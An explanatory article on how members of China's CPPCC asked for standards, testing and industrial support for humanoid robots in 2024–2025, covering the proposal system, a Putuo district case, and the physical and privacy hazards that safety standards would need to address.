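# CPPCC proposals on embodied AI and humanoid robot standards and safety

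## What is a CPPCC proposal, and why did humanoid robots reach the agenda?

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's main political advisory body. It has a National Committee in Beijing and local committees down to counties and city districts. Its members can send the government written recommendations, called proposals (*ti'an*). A department that receives a proposal must answer it but doesn't have to do what it asks. In 2024 and 2025, members and local committees asked for technical standards, testing, certification, ethical rules and industrial support for humanoid robots. Some made these requests in proposals, and others only in interviews, which departments don't have to answer.

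### An advisory body beside a legislature

The public does not elect CPPCC members. Candidates emerge from consultations within their own professional or political circles, and the standing committee of the body they would join decides whether to admit them, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024). The present National Committee has 34 sectors, including the Communist Party, eight minor parties, the trade unions, the federation of industry and commerce, science and technology, economics, religious bodies, and invited figures from Hong Kong and Macao. About 2,100 members were due at its annual session in March 2025, Xinhua reported in *What to know about CPPCC in China's democratic process* (2025).

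People from outside the Communist Party must fill at least 60 percent of the seats on each new CPPCC committee. That share is weak evidence of independence, since every member must uphold the Party's leadership and every committee works under the Party committee at its level. The sector system does give seats to people with technical knowledge, who often have a commercial stake in the subject they raise.

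The CPPCC has no legislative power, according to Carbon Brief's *Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference*. The National People's Congress (NPC) makes laws. The two bodies meet at the same time in March, and the Chinese press calls these meetings the Two Sessions. *Study of the Spirit of the 2025 Two Sessions* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Party publicity department, lists both agendas. NPC deputies examined the government's work report, the budget and an amendment to a law. CPPCC members reviewed their own committee's work and its handling of proposals, and sat in on the NPC, where they have no vote.

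NPC deputies use different instruments from CPPCC members, and they can use motions to ask directly for legislation. The NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee (2023) considered 37 motions from that year's session, 23 for five new laws and 14 for changes to eight existing ones. Deputies at every level also file "suggestions". Departments answer these much as they answer CPPCC proposals, and the similar paperwork makes the two easy to confuse. In 2025 a deputy to the people's congress of Pudong, a Shanghai district, filed a suggestion on helping the humanoid robot industry, a process that did not involve the CPPCC. The Pudong New Area Commerce Commission, in its *Supporting Opinion on Deputy's Suggestion No. 075119* (2025), offered quicker customs clearance for humanoids imported for research and labelled the opinion "planned for resolution".

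### From filing to reply

Under the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *Regulations on Proposal Work* (2024), a proposal is a written opinion or suggestion that goes through examination. If it passes, the committee registers it and hands it to a department, which must reply in writing. Individual members, parties, people's organisations, and the CPPCC's special committees and sectors may all file proposals.

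Members and groups filed 5,865 proposals by the deadline at the March 2026 national session. The *Report on the Examination of Proposals* (2026), by the National Committee's Proposals Committee, lists 5,005 of them as registered, 451 as merged with others and 409 as downgraded to "opinions and suggestions". Individual members filed nine in ten of the registered proposals, and 42 percent concerned the economy. A proposal on robots is thus one among several thousand, and registration means only that it met the committee's requirements.

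The later steps vary by place. In June 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government General Office's *Measures for Handling Municipal People's Congress Suggestions and CPPCC Proposals* (2026) set out the city's version in detail. The general office picks a lead department, normally the one already responsible for the subject, and names supporting departments if the proposal also involves their responsibilities. A department that thinks a proposal was misassigned has seven working days to object. Supporting departments have one month to send the lead a written opinion, and the lead has three months from assignment to answer the proposer, with an extension of up to three more in hard cases. Officials must consult the proposer and should, in principle, reach broad agreement before sending the formal reply. A proposer who remains formally dissatisfied can trigger a review and, if the reviewers think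 it necessary, receive a second reply within a month.

Departments do not have to carry out a proposal's request. If current policy or practical conditions prevent it, officials may explain why and seek the proposer's understanding. The National Committee also stresses that proposals are consultative. Departments had replied to 99.9 percent of proposals from the 2025 cycle, but that figure does not show how many were adopted.

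For adoption one has to look at the result that the lead department prints on the first page of its reply. Shanghai allows three labels for a CPPCC proposal:

- "Resolved or adopted" covers problems that officials have solved, even in part, or can largely solve within the year. It also covers suggestions that they have adopted in whole or in part, and matters on which rules already exist, so long as the reply explains them.
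- "Included in a plan for resolution" covers matters that officials intend to settle within three years.
- "Kept for reference" covers ideas that officials cannot act on for now.

A department can give a proposal the top label for taking up one suggestion out of several, or for pointing to a rule that predates the proposal. The label is very common. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau (2022) gave it to 48 of the 51 proposals on which it led, and the Minhang District People's Government (2019), also in Shanghai, reported it for 203 of 244. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau (2025) later reported that, of 98 deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals with the top label, nearly 80 percent had led to a specific rule or measure, which leaves roughly a fifth that had not.

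In the 2025 cycle the National Committee chose 76 priority proposals and supervised their handling. Even when a law follows a proposal, it can be hard to tell whether the proposal made a difference. Zeng's *Frank Advice, Practical Measures, Shared Consensus*, an *Economic Daily* survey of proposal work, describes the case of Shi Guilu, a businessman who had proposed a law on barrier-free environments. Legislative officials contacted Shi and explained the drafting they had done in recent years, and the NPC's standing committee passed the law in June 2023. Shi called it the best return on the effort, but the officials' account suggests that the law was coming regardless of his proposal.

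### Proposal 156067 in Putuo

One robot proposal can be examined more closely because its papers are public. It is a 2026 case from Shanghai's Putuo district, later than the main run of humanoid proposals in 2024 and 2025. The papers include the supporting opinions, which departments should not normally publish under Shanghai's new city rules. Those rules cover proposals to the city committee and came out a month after the reply in this case, so they help explain the labels in the Putuo papers but did not govern them.

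Ma Le, a member of the CPPCC committee of Putuo district, asked the district to take advantage of embodied AI (artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body) and build a centre for the robot industry. The proposal had four headings, none of them about safety: strengthen the local supply chain, concentrate on embodied AI as a new field, open up more places to use robots, and improve conditions for firms.

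Three local government bodies each issued a *Supporting Opinion on Proposal No. 156067* (2026) in March. The Putuo District Civil Affairs Bureau labelled its opinion of 12 March "partly adopted or resolved". It offered to encourage suitable care homes to try care robots, provided that residents stayed safe and basic care did not suffer. It would also collect the homes' requirements, such as robots that help people walk or eat, and pass them to manufacturers. The Taopu Town People's Government labelled its opinion of 20 March "adopted". The town already had 24 AI and robotics companies, and its government promised a task force to bring in a further robot project. The Caoyang Xincun Subdistrict Office labelled its opinion of 31 March "resolved/adopted". Its offers included help with company registration and holiday childcare for the staff of robot firms.

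The Putuo District Science and Technology Commission issued the lead reply on 19 May. Its *Reply to Proposal No. 156067* (2026) labelled the proposal "adopted or resolved", without the earlier "partly". Putuo does use that word in lead replies. In its *Reply to Proposal No. 152051* (2023), the Putuo investment promotion office told the same member that it had "partly adopted or resolved" a proposal on attracting investment. But under Shanghai's rules, a supporting department's label is only a reference for the lead department, and partial adoption would count as adoption anyway under the city's definition.

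Much of what the commission listed was already under way, so the label does not mean that Ma's proposal produced all of it. The commission cited an October 2025 trade fair with a section for embodied AI robots, a research project on safe and trustworthy embodied AI that won funding in 2025, and cleaning robots working in two parks. Its further commitments included an incubator, an investment fund and a possible test ground for robots using 6G communications.

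The passage on testing is the most relevant to standards. The National Robot Test and Evaluation Center has its headquarters in Putuo. By the commission's account, the centre handles more than 70 percent of the market-access certification of robot products in China and has drawn up over 100 standards. The commission undertook to help it develop tests for humanoids. It justified this on grounds of industrial advantage, saying it wanted to strengthen the district's voice in the industry and take the "commanding heights" of standards. The lead reply omits the one explicit protection for users, which was the civil affairs bureau's condition about the safety of care-home residents.

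### Robots, standards and certificates

Embodied AI, also translated as "embodied intelligence", is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, so the term excludes a chatbot on a phone. The Minhang District People's Government's *Explanation of Draft Measures for the Embodied Intelligence Industry* (2026) adds that such a system can actively learn and evolve. A humanoid robot is the usual example, but Xinhua's *Futuristic buzzwords illustrate China's vision for people's well-being* (2025) also describes a six-legged robot that guides blind people. Humanoids have a human-like form, on legs or wheels, and their makers intend them for varied tasks, whereas an ordinary factory robot stays in one place and repeats one job.

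A call for "standards" can refer to mandatory standards, voluntary standards, testing or certification. Suppose a standard limits the force with which a robot's arm may strike a person. If it is a mandatory national standard, a company that sells a robot exceeding the limit breaks the law. If it is a voluntary standard, whether national, industry-wide or from an association, companies may generally ignore it, although a customer can still require it in a contract. To test the robot, a laboratory makes the arm strike a sensor and records the force. To certify it, an accredited body formally states that the product has passed the tests and meets the standard. A robot can go through many tests without being certified, and certification to a voluntary standard does not by itself keep uncertified rivals off the market.

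### How humanoids became a national priority

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads on robot policy, had begun to address standards before the 2024 proposals. In October 2023 it issued the *Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots*. By 2025 the ministry wanted China to have a first version of an innovation system, breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" (the control of movement) and limbs, and complete robots of an advanced international level in batch production. It also wanted two or three globally influential companies and two or three industrial clusters by then. By 2027 it wanted a secure supply chain, large-scale production and an industry that had become an important new source of economic growth.

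In the same document's chapter on standards and safety, the ministry called for faster work on national, industry and association standards, for test methods covering intelligence, reliability and safety, and for testing bodies able to meet demand for certification. It also called for risk assessments of whole robots, key components, software and algorithms, for stronger cybersecurity, and for research into ethical norms. It did not call for a mandatory standard. Members who asked for standards and ethical rules in 2024 were therefore asking, at least in part, for work the ministry had already announced.

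Political backing grew in March 2025, when embodied AI appeared in the government's annual work report for the first time. The report listed it among the "industries of the future", with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, and promised a mechanism to increase funding for them. Local governments then set targets. In August 2025 Shanghai, which has about a third of China's robotics industry, said it wanted 100 leading companies, 100 uses and 100 globally competitive products by 2027, with core output above 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to the Pudong government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025). Members of Shanghai's CPPCC committee had urged the city to industrialise humanoids that January, as Zhou reported in *City eyed as humanoid robotics hub* (2025).

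By the end of 2025 China had more than 140 makers of humanoids and more than 330 models, and by July 2026 it had more than 400 models. But Chinese companies built only 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, compared with a yearly output of 556,000 industrial robots, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a German research institute on China. Most of the humanoids went to training centres, laboratories, logistics and factories, where they did limited tasks in small trials. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, said they were half as efficient as human workers in factories. They also cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, while one brokerage estimated that the price would have to be about 160,000 yuan for a factory to recover its money in two years.

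MERICS attributes official support for humanoid robots, still an immature product, to China's shrinking workforce and rising wages, and to the Party leadership's wish to keep whole industrial supply chains inside the country. Chinese carmakers already have the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need, so they can move into robotics fairly easily. MERICS also sees a broader faith under Xi Jinping that technology can solve economic and social problems, from elderly care to gaps in surveillance, and it lists military modernisation among the possible uses. Some of this is the institute's interpretation of official motives, but the work report and the 2023 goals support the economic part.

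The rush also gave the industry a commercial reason to want standards. Developers struggle to share training data because their hardware and software differ. Makers are in a price war, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has warned publicly that an overcrowded humanoid market could produce overcapacity and squeeze research budgets. MERICS thinks the standards committee MIIT has since set up may drive some makers out of the market.

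## What did members ask for in 2024 and 2025?

Members mostly asked for help building and selling robots. In March 2025, two members of the CPPCC's National Committee complained that China lacked standards for humanoids, and one also complained about gaps in safety and ethical rules. But they proposed subsidies, trial sites, shared tools and training as remedies. Nearly all of this comes from interviews. The best-documented filed proposals on humanoids from these two years went to the CPPCC's Shanghai committee and concerned parts, reliability and markets.

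### The March 2024 session

The public record for March 2024 contains only one detailed set of demands about humanoid robots from a National Committee member. They came from Xu Lijin, who chairs the Wuhu Robot Industry Development Group, a robot company. Xu made them in an interview with a trade newspaper, China Electronics News (2024), and the article mentions no filed proposal.

Xu thought Chinese humanoids trailed foreign ones because the country had started late. Their limbs were too weak, their "cerebellum" was not agile enough and their "brain" was not clever enough. They were also expensive because they needed many extra sensors, machine vision and AI software. Xu wanted national research bodies to work together on operating systems, controllers, joints and simulation tools, and to set up a base for trying out new technology before full production. Xu also proposed that the government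 provide a shared computing centre for humanoids, that customers try robots before their designs were final, and that competitions be held to find new uses for them.

Three of Xu's four research targets (brain, cerebellum and limbs) were already in MIIT's 2023 *Guiding Opinions*, and Xu added the fourth, "senses". So in the interview Xu largely endorsed existing policy and asked the state to commit more resources to it.

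Xu brought up standards only at the end, and for different machines: high-end industrial robots in car, semiconductor, railway and aerospace plants. Xu wanted research on standards for these robots' work processes, algorithms, modular design, reliability and "*anquan* data models". *Anquan* can mean safety or security, so even this last item may have been about protecting data. Xu's stated purpose was to help Chinese robots move into more advanced uses.

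He Han, a National Committee member who would speak about humanoids a year later, spoke in 2024 about the circulation of data. He Han, who at the time chaired Shanxi Data Flow Valley, a business park that attracts companies with cheap data, told the same newspaper that China should link up its regional data exchanges. With better links, some health insurance claims that took two weeks could take two minutes. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke at the 2024 session about general AI and the need to train talent for it, according to Global Times.

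No known proposal from the March 2024 national session deals with humanoid robots, whether from an individual member or from the central committee of one of the eight minor parties. Someone may still have filed one, since members file thousands a year and many of the texts are never published.

### Xu Lijin and He Han in March 2025

A year later both members discussed humanoids with China Electronics News (2025). By then He Han was chief executive of Tianyu Digital Technology, a listed company. Xu named five obstacles, four of which the newspaper printed, and He Han named five missing "platforms". Each made three recommendations. The table pairs each problem with the recommendation that comes closest to addressing it.

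| Speaker | Problem | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Lijin | Uses differ so much that no technical approach suits them all | Pilot sites where the work is easy and demand is high, such as guiding visitors, care, manufacturing and emergencies |
| Xu Lijin | Sensors lack precision and stability, and robots plan poorly in complex settings | A shared library of scenario data to improve algorithms; support for first-of-a-kind equipment |
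| Xu Lijin | Standards and certification lag, so products do not fit together, quality varies and the bar for market entry is unclear | None |
| Xu Lijin | Robots may injure people or leak data, their human likeness may cause ethical problems, and the regulatory framework is incomplete | None |
| He Han | Companies duplicate work on the "brain" and "cerebellum" | A national plan for embodied AI; common development kits |
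| He Han | Good 3D data are scarce and expensive | Common platforms that include 3D datasets |
| He Han | Interfaces, communication protocols and data formats lack unified standards | None directly, though common kits could help |
| He Han | There is no shared platform for pilot production and open testing | None directly, though common platforms could include one |
| He Han | Few people understand both machinery and AI models | University courses with more practical work |

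The article thus offers no remedy for the two regulatory problems Xu raises. Its headline calls for a "standardised scenario library", which would hold data in a common form on the settings in which robots work, so that developers could improve their algorithms. The library would not set standards for robots or limit what they may do.

In the published interview, Xu described a regulatory problem but asked for commercial support. The newspaper's framing may partly explain this gap. It presented the three recommendations as Xu's answer to how to speed up mass production and sales, and few people would answer that by asking for regulation. Xu may also have asked for standards elsewhere, or in a part of the interview that the newspaper cut, as it apparently cut the fifth obstacle.

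Xu's commercial interest favors the same approach. Support for first-of-a-kind equipment helps a manufacturer sell the first units of a new product, and pilot sites give it customers, so the head of a robot group gains from both. Certification could help or hurt such a company, because it would have to pay for tests but might lose some low-quality competitors. The pilot sites are also hard to reconcile with Xu's own warning, because they would include care settings, where robots would work near frail people before the rules were complete. Xu did want to start where the technical difficulty was low, but a technically easy task can still hurt someone if it goes wrong.

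The problems He Han raised match the remedies better. Companies that adopted the same development kit would probably end up with the same interfaces and data formats, even without a formal standard. As head of a technology company, He Han could also expect to gain from cheaper shared tools. But none of the five problems concerns injury, privacy or ethics. The testing platform is for *zhongshi*, the stage between a prototype and mass production, when a company finds out whether its product works and can be made in quantity. Such a platform could also test for hazards, but He Han did not ask for that.

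### Compatibility and safety

A compatibility standard lets products work together, for example by fixing the shape of a connector or the format of a message so that one company's robot hand works with another company's arm. A safety standard limits the harm a product may do. Robots with interchangeable parts could still be unsafe, for example if they are liable to fall on people.

Compatibility and safety standards sometimes overlap. For example, if every brand used the same emergency-stop signal, a factory could halt all its robots at once. But manufacturers have a reason to agree on compatibility without compulsion, because it cuts their costs. Safety work often adds to those costs, and much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the robot. It is therefore hard to tell how far a call for "unified standards" concerns safety unless the speaker explains what the standards should cover.

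He Han explained that "standards" meant compatibility. Xu's complaint about standards combined compatibility with quality and market entry. Xu listed physical harm and data leaks as a separate obstacle.

Officials had also put technical standards first. MIIT's 2024 plan for a humanoid standards committee listed safety as one of five branches of a future standards system. But it called for urgent work on perception and decision-making, handling ability, component interfaces, and simulation and testing, and proposed only preliminary research on safety and ethics standards. In Shanghai, two humanoid standards came out in 2024, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. One was a guide to classifying and grading humanoids, and the other graded the stages of embodied AI's development.

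Xu Xiaolan, a CPPCC member who chairs the Chinese Institute of Electronics, was more positive than Xu Lijin. In August 2025 she told China Electronics News that China had put an initial system of robot standards work in place and was speeding up testing and certification services. Both accounts can be right, since she was speaking of robots in general and Xu Lijin of humanoids. She was also describing progress in a field where her own institute had a large part, since MIIT's plan gave it the secretariat of the new standards committee.

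An explicit safety request came a year later from outside the CPPCC. In March 2026 Lei Jun, an NPC deputy and the founder of the electronics and car company Xiaomi, called for stronger safety standards for people and robots working together, the World Internet Conference (2026) reported. Lei also wanted each humanoid to carry a unique code so it could be traced throughout its life. CPPCC members' reported remarks from 2024 and 2025 contain nothing as specific. China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) reports that, also in March 2026, officials of the MIIT standards committee distinguished safety standards from standards that reduce the cost of adapting products, and called the safety standards the most pressing.

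### Researchers, a nuclear operator and investors

Other National Committee members also spoke about robots in interviews in March 2025. Qiao Hong, a robotics scientist who heads a laboratory on multimodal AI, came closest to making safety a condition of growth. Her employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, develops its own "Q-series" humanoids. Before the session opened on 4 March, she said that mass production was not enough and that the field had to focus on "reliability, stability, versatility, intelligence and safety", according to China Daily's *China leads global progress in humanoid robot development* (2025). She did not name a hazard, a standard or a department that should act, so this was more a statement of priorities than a request.

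Zhao Xiaoguang, a researcher at the same institute, wanted more places for robots to work. She told the *China Securities Journal* (2025) that only practice would expose the faults in their equipment, software and training. She pointed to a plan in Beijing's Yizhuang district to open more than 10,000 robot "jobs" within two years, with almost 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) of purchases. She also wanted basic research on human movement, brain-like perception and materials such as electronic skin. In elderly care, she envisaged robots doing heavy work such as lifting people into wheelchairs, according to Global Times' *Transforming elderly care with robots*. Such trials can make later products safer, but only if someone controls the risk to people nearby, which Zhao's published remarks do not address.

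Lu Tiezhong chairs China National Nuclear Power, which uses robots to inspect and clear underwater tunnels. Before people can do this work, the operator has to stop the generating unit, drain the tunnel and check that the workers have enough oxygen. Lu told the *Journal* that such robots do not have to be humanoid as long as they solve the plant's problems. The safety benefit of keeping workers out of the tunnels does not depend on the human form, for which other members wanted public support.

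Zhu Songchun spoke about AI again in 2025. In a March press round-up, Zhu said an embodied AI could control a wheeled humanoid, a two-legged one or a robot dog, with a value system and a decision system guiding its work in each body. Zhu was describing a design and did not ask for any rule, though someone could argue from the description that the values need rules of their own.

The *Journal* also quoted members from business. Liu Yonghao, who chairs New Hope Group, an investor in several robot companies, said he might buy a humanoid himself if the price were right. Xu Lijin proposed a campaign to fill gaps in the supply chain and bring costs down. But Jiang Ying, who chairs the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte China, said humanoids were still confined to fairly simple tasks, such as one step on a production line, and were far from being general-purpose machines.

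Some members planned to raise AI safety and regulation that March, but not for robots. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, intended to focus on the risks of large AI models, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). Li Jinghong, a professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose a law to promote AI. Lü Hongbing, a lawyer, preferred administrative regulations because legislation takes so long.

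### The filed proposals in Shanghai

Members of Shanghai's CPPCC committee submitted proposals on humanoids during the city's January 2025 session. Zhou's *Advisers foresee Shanghai as humanoid robotics hub* (2025) describes three of them.

Advisers from the Shanghai Federation of Industry and Commerce wanted faster research on motors, drivers, sensors and controller chips. Shanghai lacked some core components and relied on imports for key parts.

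A collective proposal from the Shanghai Association for Science and Technology dealt with the quality of Chinese products, which lagged behind foreign ones in precision, lifespan and reliability. It recommended that companies share a data bank of robot actions and knowledge, build a joint computing centre and develop large models that handle several kinds of data. The advisers expected this to cut research costs.

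Twelve members filed a joint proposal asking the city to assess where humanoid robots would be feasible and worth the money, then list the most promising settings. Companies would develop their technology to suit those settings. Zhang Jianhua, a vice-president of Shanghai University who helped draft the proposal, said robots would start with narrow uses, then move on to carrying goods in warehouses, shops and restaurants. They would enter homes, offices, care facilities and hotels later.

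The reliability request matters for safety because a joint that fails under load can injure someone, although a reliable robot can still be dangerous if it moves with too much force. The order of expansion also matters for safety, because robots would gain experience elsewhere before entering homes. The members justified both requests on industrial grounds, and in Zhou's account none of the three proposals asks for a safety standard, a certificate or an ethical rule.

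### He Xiaopeng's request for subsidies

He Xiaopeng is chairman and chief executive of XPeng, an electric-car company that also develops humanoids. He is an NPC deputy, so the four submissions he made in March 2025 were not CPPCC proposals, although Jiemian's *XPeng's He Xiaopeng calls for policies on humanoid robots, smart driving* uses the word "proposals" for them. One asked for subsidies, modelled on the early support for electric cars, to encourage businesses and consumers to buy "L3-level" humanoids. Jiemian does not define the level, but the term resembles the grades used for self-driving vehicles.

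This was a more direct request for money than any reported from CPPCC members, and it would have helped He Xiaopeng's own company. As of March 2026, XPeng hoped to mass-produce a commercial robot by the end of the year and a household version in about three years, the China Securities Journal (2026) reported. Between 70 and 80 percent of its car software developers were also working on robots. In 2026, He Xiaopeng asked for support in developing and commercialising the onboard "brains" of advanced humanoids.

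In the 2025 submissions on cars, He Xiaopeng asked for the law to settle who is liable when a smart vehicle has an accident, and for industry standards on insuring such vehicles. Jiemian reports no similar request for robots, though a household humanoid would raise many of the same questions about who pays for an injury.

### The bubble warning

On 27 November 2025 China's state planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said more than 150 companies were making very similar machines and that China had to stop these from flooding the market and crowding out real research, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). The report compared the boom to earlier overspending on bike-sharing and semiconductors, where many small companies later disappeared.

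Sales were small for so many makers. The Chinese company AgiBot made 5,168 of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in *China Today* (2026). That left fewer than 8,000 for all the others. The wider robot industry was also getting more crowded. *Science and Technology Daily* (2025) reported more than 110,000 new companies in half a year, though most of these must do something other than make complete humanoids. It still listed missing standards among the industry's problems.

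He Xiaopeng's proposed subsidy is the hardest request to reconcile with the warning, because it would create demand for robots that customers might not otherwise find worth buying and so help makers of near-copies survive. The effect of Xu Lijin's proposed support for first-of-a-kind equipment would depend on how strictly officials judged what was new. If they were lenient, the government could end up paying for many almost identical machines.

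The requests for shared resources fit the agency's position much better, since it still backed the industry but wanted less duplication. He Han wanted common platforms because companies were repeating one another's work, and the Shanghai advisers wanted a joint data bank and computing centre for similar reasons. Li promised to promote the sharing and consolidation of technology across the country, speed up research on core technology and support facilities for training and testing robots.

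Li also promised mechanisms for companies to enter and leave the market, with the stated aim of fair competition. Bloomberg did not mention a safety requirement in its account of the briefing. The promise is closely related to Xu's complaint that the bar for entry was unclear, and a safety test could serve as that bar.

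## Which dangers were the safety and ethical rules meant to address?

Members were concerned about injury, data leaks, and the social effects of machines that resemble people. Xu Lijin named all three in March 2025 but did not explain how they arise. Engineers have worked out most of the detail on injury, which is also the easiest danger to test for. Social effects are the hardest to write into a standard, because they can take months to appear and depend on the user as much as on the robot.

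### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

An emergency stop that halts a factory arm can make a two-legged robot fall. The arm stays where it is because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can bring it down, and it may topple even with every joint locked, as Prather and Keller explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

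An object at rest stays up if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A wide wheeled base keeps that area large and constant, but a walking robot's area shrinks to one foot at each step, when a push can move the centre of mass outside it. The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and almost all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 450 joules (66 × 9.8 × 0.7), as much as a 10 kg sack falling about 4.6 metres.

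This also makes it harder to rate safety equipment the usual way, by estimating how often its parts fail dangerously per hour. That method works for a brake, but a humanoid can fall with every part in working order because the floor is wet or someone bumps into it. Prather and Keller therefore want engineers to measure how often a robot succeeds at real tasks, much as they already do for self-driving cars.

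One partial solution is to put the robot into a stable pose before anyone gets close. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, watches for people and then moves aside, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting down takes time and working motors, so it won't help in a sudden power failure.

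### What a laboratory could measure

Prather and Keller give examples of tests for balance, falls and contact with people. The table combines these with checks on stopping and batteries.

| Hazard | What the laboratory does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of balance | Pushes the robot on flat, sloping and uneven floors; makes it walk and carry loads | Strongest push it withstands, recovery time, stumbles and falls |
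| Falling | Knocks the robot over on purpose | Force of impact, final pose, whether it recovers |
| Contact | Has the robot guide a person or hand over an object | Force on the person, the robot's stability |
| Stopping | Presses the emergency stop during different movements | Time and distance to a stable pose, direction of any fall |
| Battery | Overcharges, short-circuits and crushes battery cells | Overheating, leaks, fire |

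Battery tests need the least new work. Shaoshan Liu's *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests borrowing two standards from the electric-car industry, IEC 62133 and ISO 6469. Officials of the MIIT standards committee listed batteries as urgent safety work in March 2026, China Daily reported. They also wanted rules on when a robot may decide for itself and when a human should intervene.

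A robot that passes its tests may still be unsafe at work, because there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone can test. Prather and Keller concede that nobody has proved that good test results carry over to a real workplace, but they still expect performance in tests and at work to be related. They suggest stricter balance requirements for robots that will mix with the public than for those that only occasionally meet trained staff.

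### The gap in international standards

In mid-2026 there was still no published international safety standard written for robots that must balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The Robot Report noted that the new edition includes earlier rules for robots that work beside people. Those rules protect people by keeping the robot at a distance or limiting the force of contact, and they assume the robot stands on a stable base.

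Both methods are harder to apply to a humanoid. Prather and Keller illustrate a safe distance with a zone around the robot whose radius equals its height, adjusted for its speed. For an average humanoid, the zone would be more than three metres across, which is practical in a warehouse but would fill many bedrooms. The existing contact limits are based on the point at which contact starts to hurt, but they were written only for single robot arms. The group considers the right limits for humanoids completely unknown.

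ISO has begun to fill the gap for workplaces with a new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was a committee draft in June 2026. In its project proposal, ISO argued that existing standards left out balancing robots that were already in use. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot-parts supplier involved in the drafting. That would mean publication in about mid-2028.

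The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. For household robots, it refers to ISO 13482, whose current edition is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). That edition requires designers to minimise the danger of tipping over but relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not change their footing as they move. Neither document therefore adequately covers the stability of a two-legged household robot.

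A replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting final approval in June 2026. ISO says it takes account of physical contact between people and robots. But Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that it sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. If Lee is right, two laboratories could examine the same robot under the new standard and reach different conclusions.

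### Lifting an older person

Elderly care was the area where members' hopes for robots were most at odds with the state of safety rules. Three National Committee members discussed it in interviews with Global Times in March 2025. Zhao Xiaoguang, the robotics researcher, described families struggling to lift someone weighing 50 to 60 kg into a wheelchair. Some Chinese companies had introduced robots that slide two mechanical arms under the person's armpits, but the robots were still in trials.

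The robot cannot keep a safe distance here because it has to hold the person. It also has to balance the extra weight. If a 66 kg robot holds a 55 kg person 40 cm in front of it, their combined centre of mass moves forward by about 18 cm, so a two-legged model would have to lean back or brace itself. Stopping may not keep the person safe either, since a robot that lets go drops the person and one that freezes may leave them hanging by the armpits. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift about 23 kg, less than half the weight Zhao had in mind.

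How safely a robot can lift someone depends heavily on how much force that person's body can take. A British Standards Institute spokesperson, quoted in Raconteur's *What happens when your robots go haywire*, said the evidence for configuring safe robots came from fit, healthy volunteers of working age, and questioned whether it was valid for public places. That evidence is even less useful for judging how much force an 85-year-old with brittle bones can take. Prather and Keller rate care of elderly and disabled people among the uses with the highest stakes, and think the rules for collaborative robots don't cover helping someone out of bed.

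Members were nevertheless enthusiastic about a new international standard for care robots, drafted under China's leadership. China's market regulator announced it on 27 February 2025, days before the Two Sessions, and called it a benchmark for design, manufacturing, testing and certification, according to Xinhua's *China leads global effort with int'l standard for elderly-care robots* (2025). Xu Lijin told Global Times that the standard "redefines market entry rules" and could push out companies with outdated products. Zhao said China had "set up the framework that others are obliged to follow".

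The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) "does not cover safety requirements of robots". ("AAL" is active assisted living, technology that helps people live independently.) It deals with noise, power use, reliability, ease of use, monitoring, and data security and privacy. Prather and Keller quote a requirement that robots that help people move about, other than wheeled or wearable ones, should be able to finish their intended tasks. A manufacturer could meet this standard without anyone having checked what happens if something goes wrong while a robot is lifting a person.

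The standard is also voluntary, despite Zhao's remark, and the commission does not certify products itself. Xu may still be right about the market if Chinese buyers or officials insist on the standard, but it would then exclude robots for performing poorly rather than for being unsafe.

### Cameras, microphones and remote access

Zhao expected robots that inspect wards to be among the first in wide use. Her team's prototype had "eyes" to read facial expressions and "ears" to pick up breathing, and could assess residents' breathing and heart rate without touching them. Such a robot is much less likely to injure anyone than one that lifts people, but it is a bigger threat to privacy because it has to watch residents closely.

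Household robots need cameras to find their way, and many need microphones to take spoken orders. The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), from ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, says that such robots constantly collect images, sounds and spatial data, and that existing data-protection rules were not designed for them. A robot's camera may record nothing sensitive in an empty corridor but capture intimate images in a bathroom. Companies can use recordings to improve their AI models, which gives them a reason to keep more data than the robot's task requires. In a care home, the manufacturer, the software supplier and the home may each hold some of the data, so a resident may not know whom to ask to delete it.

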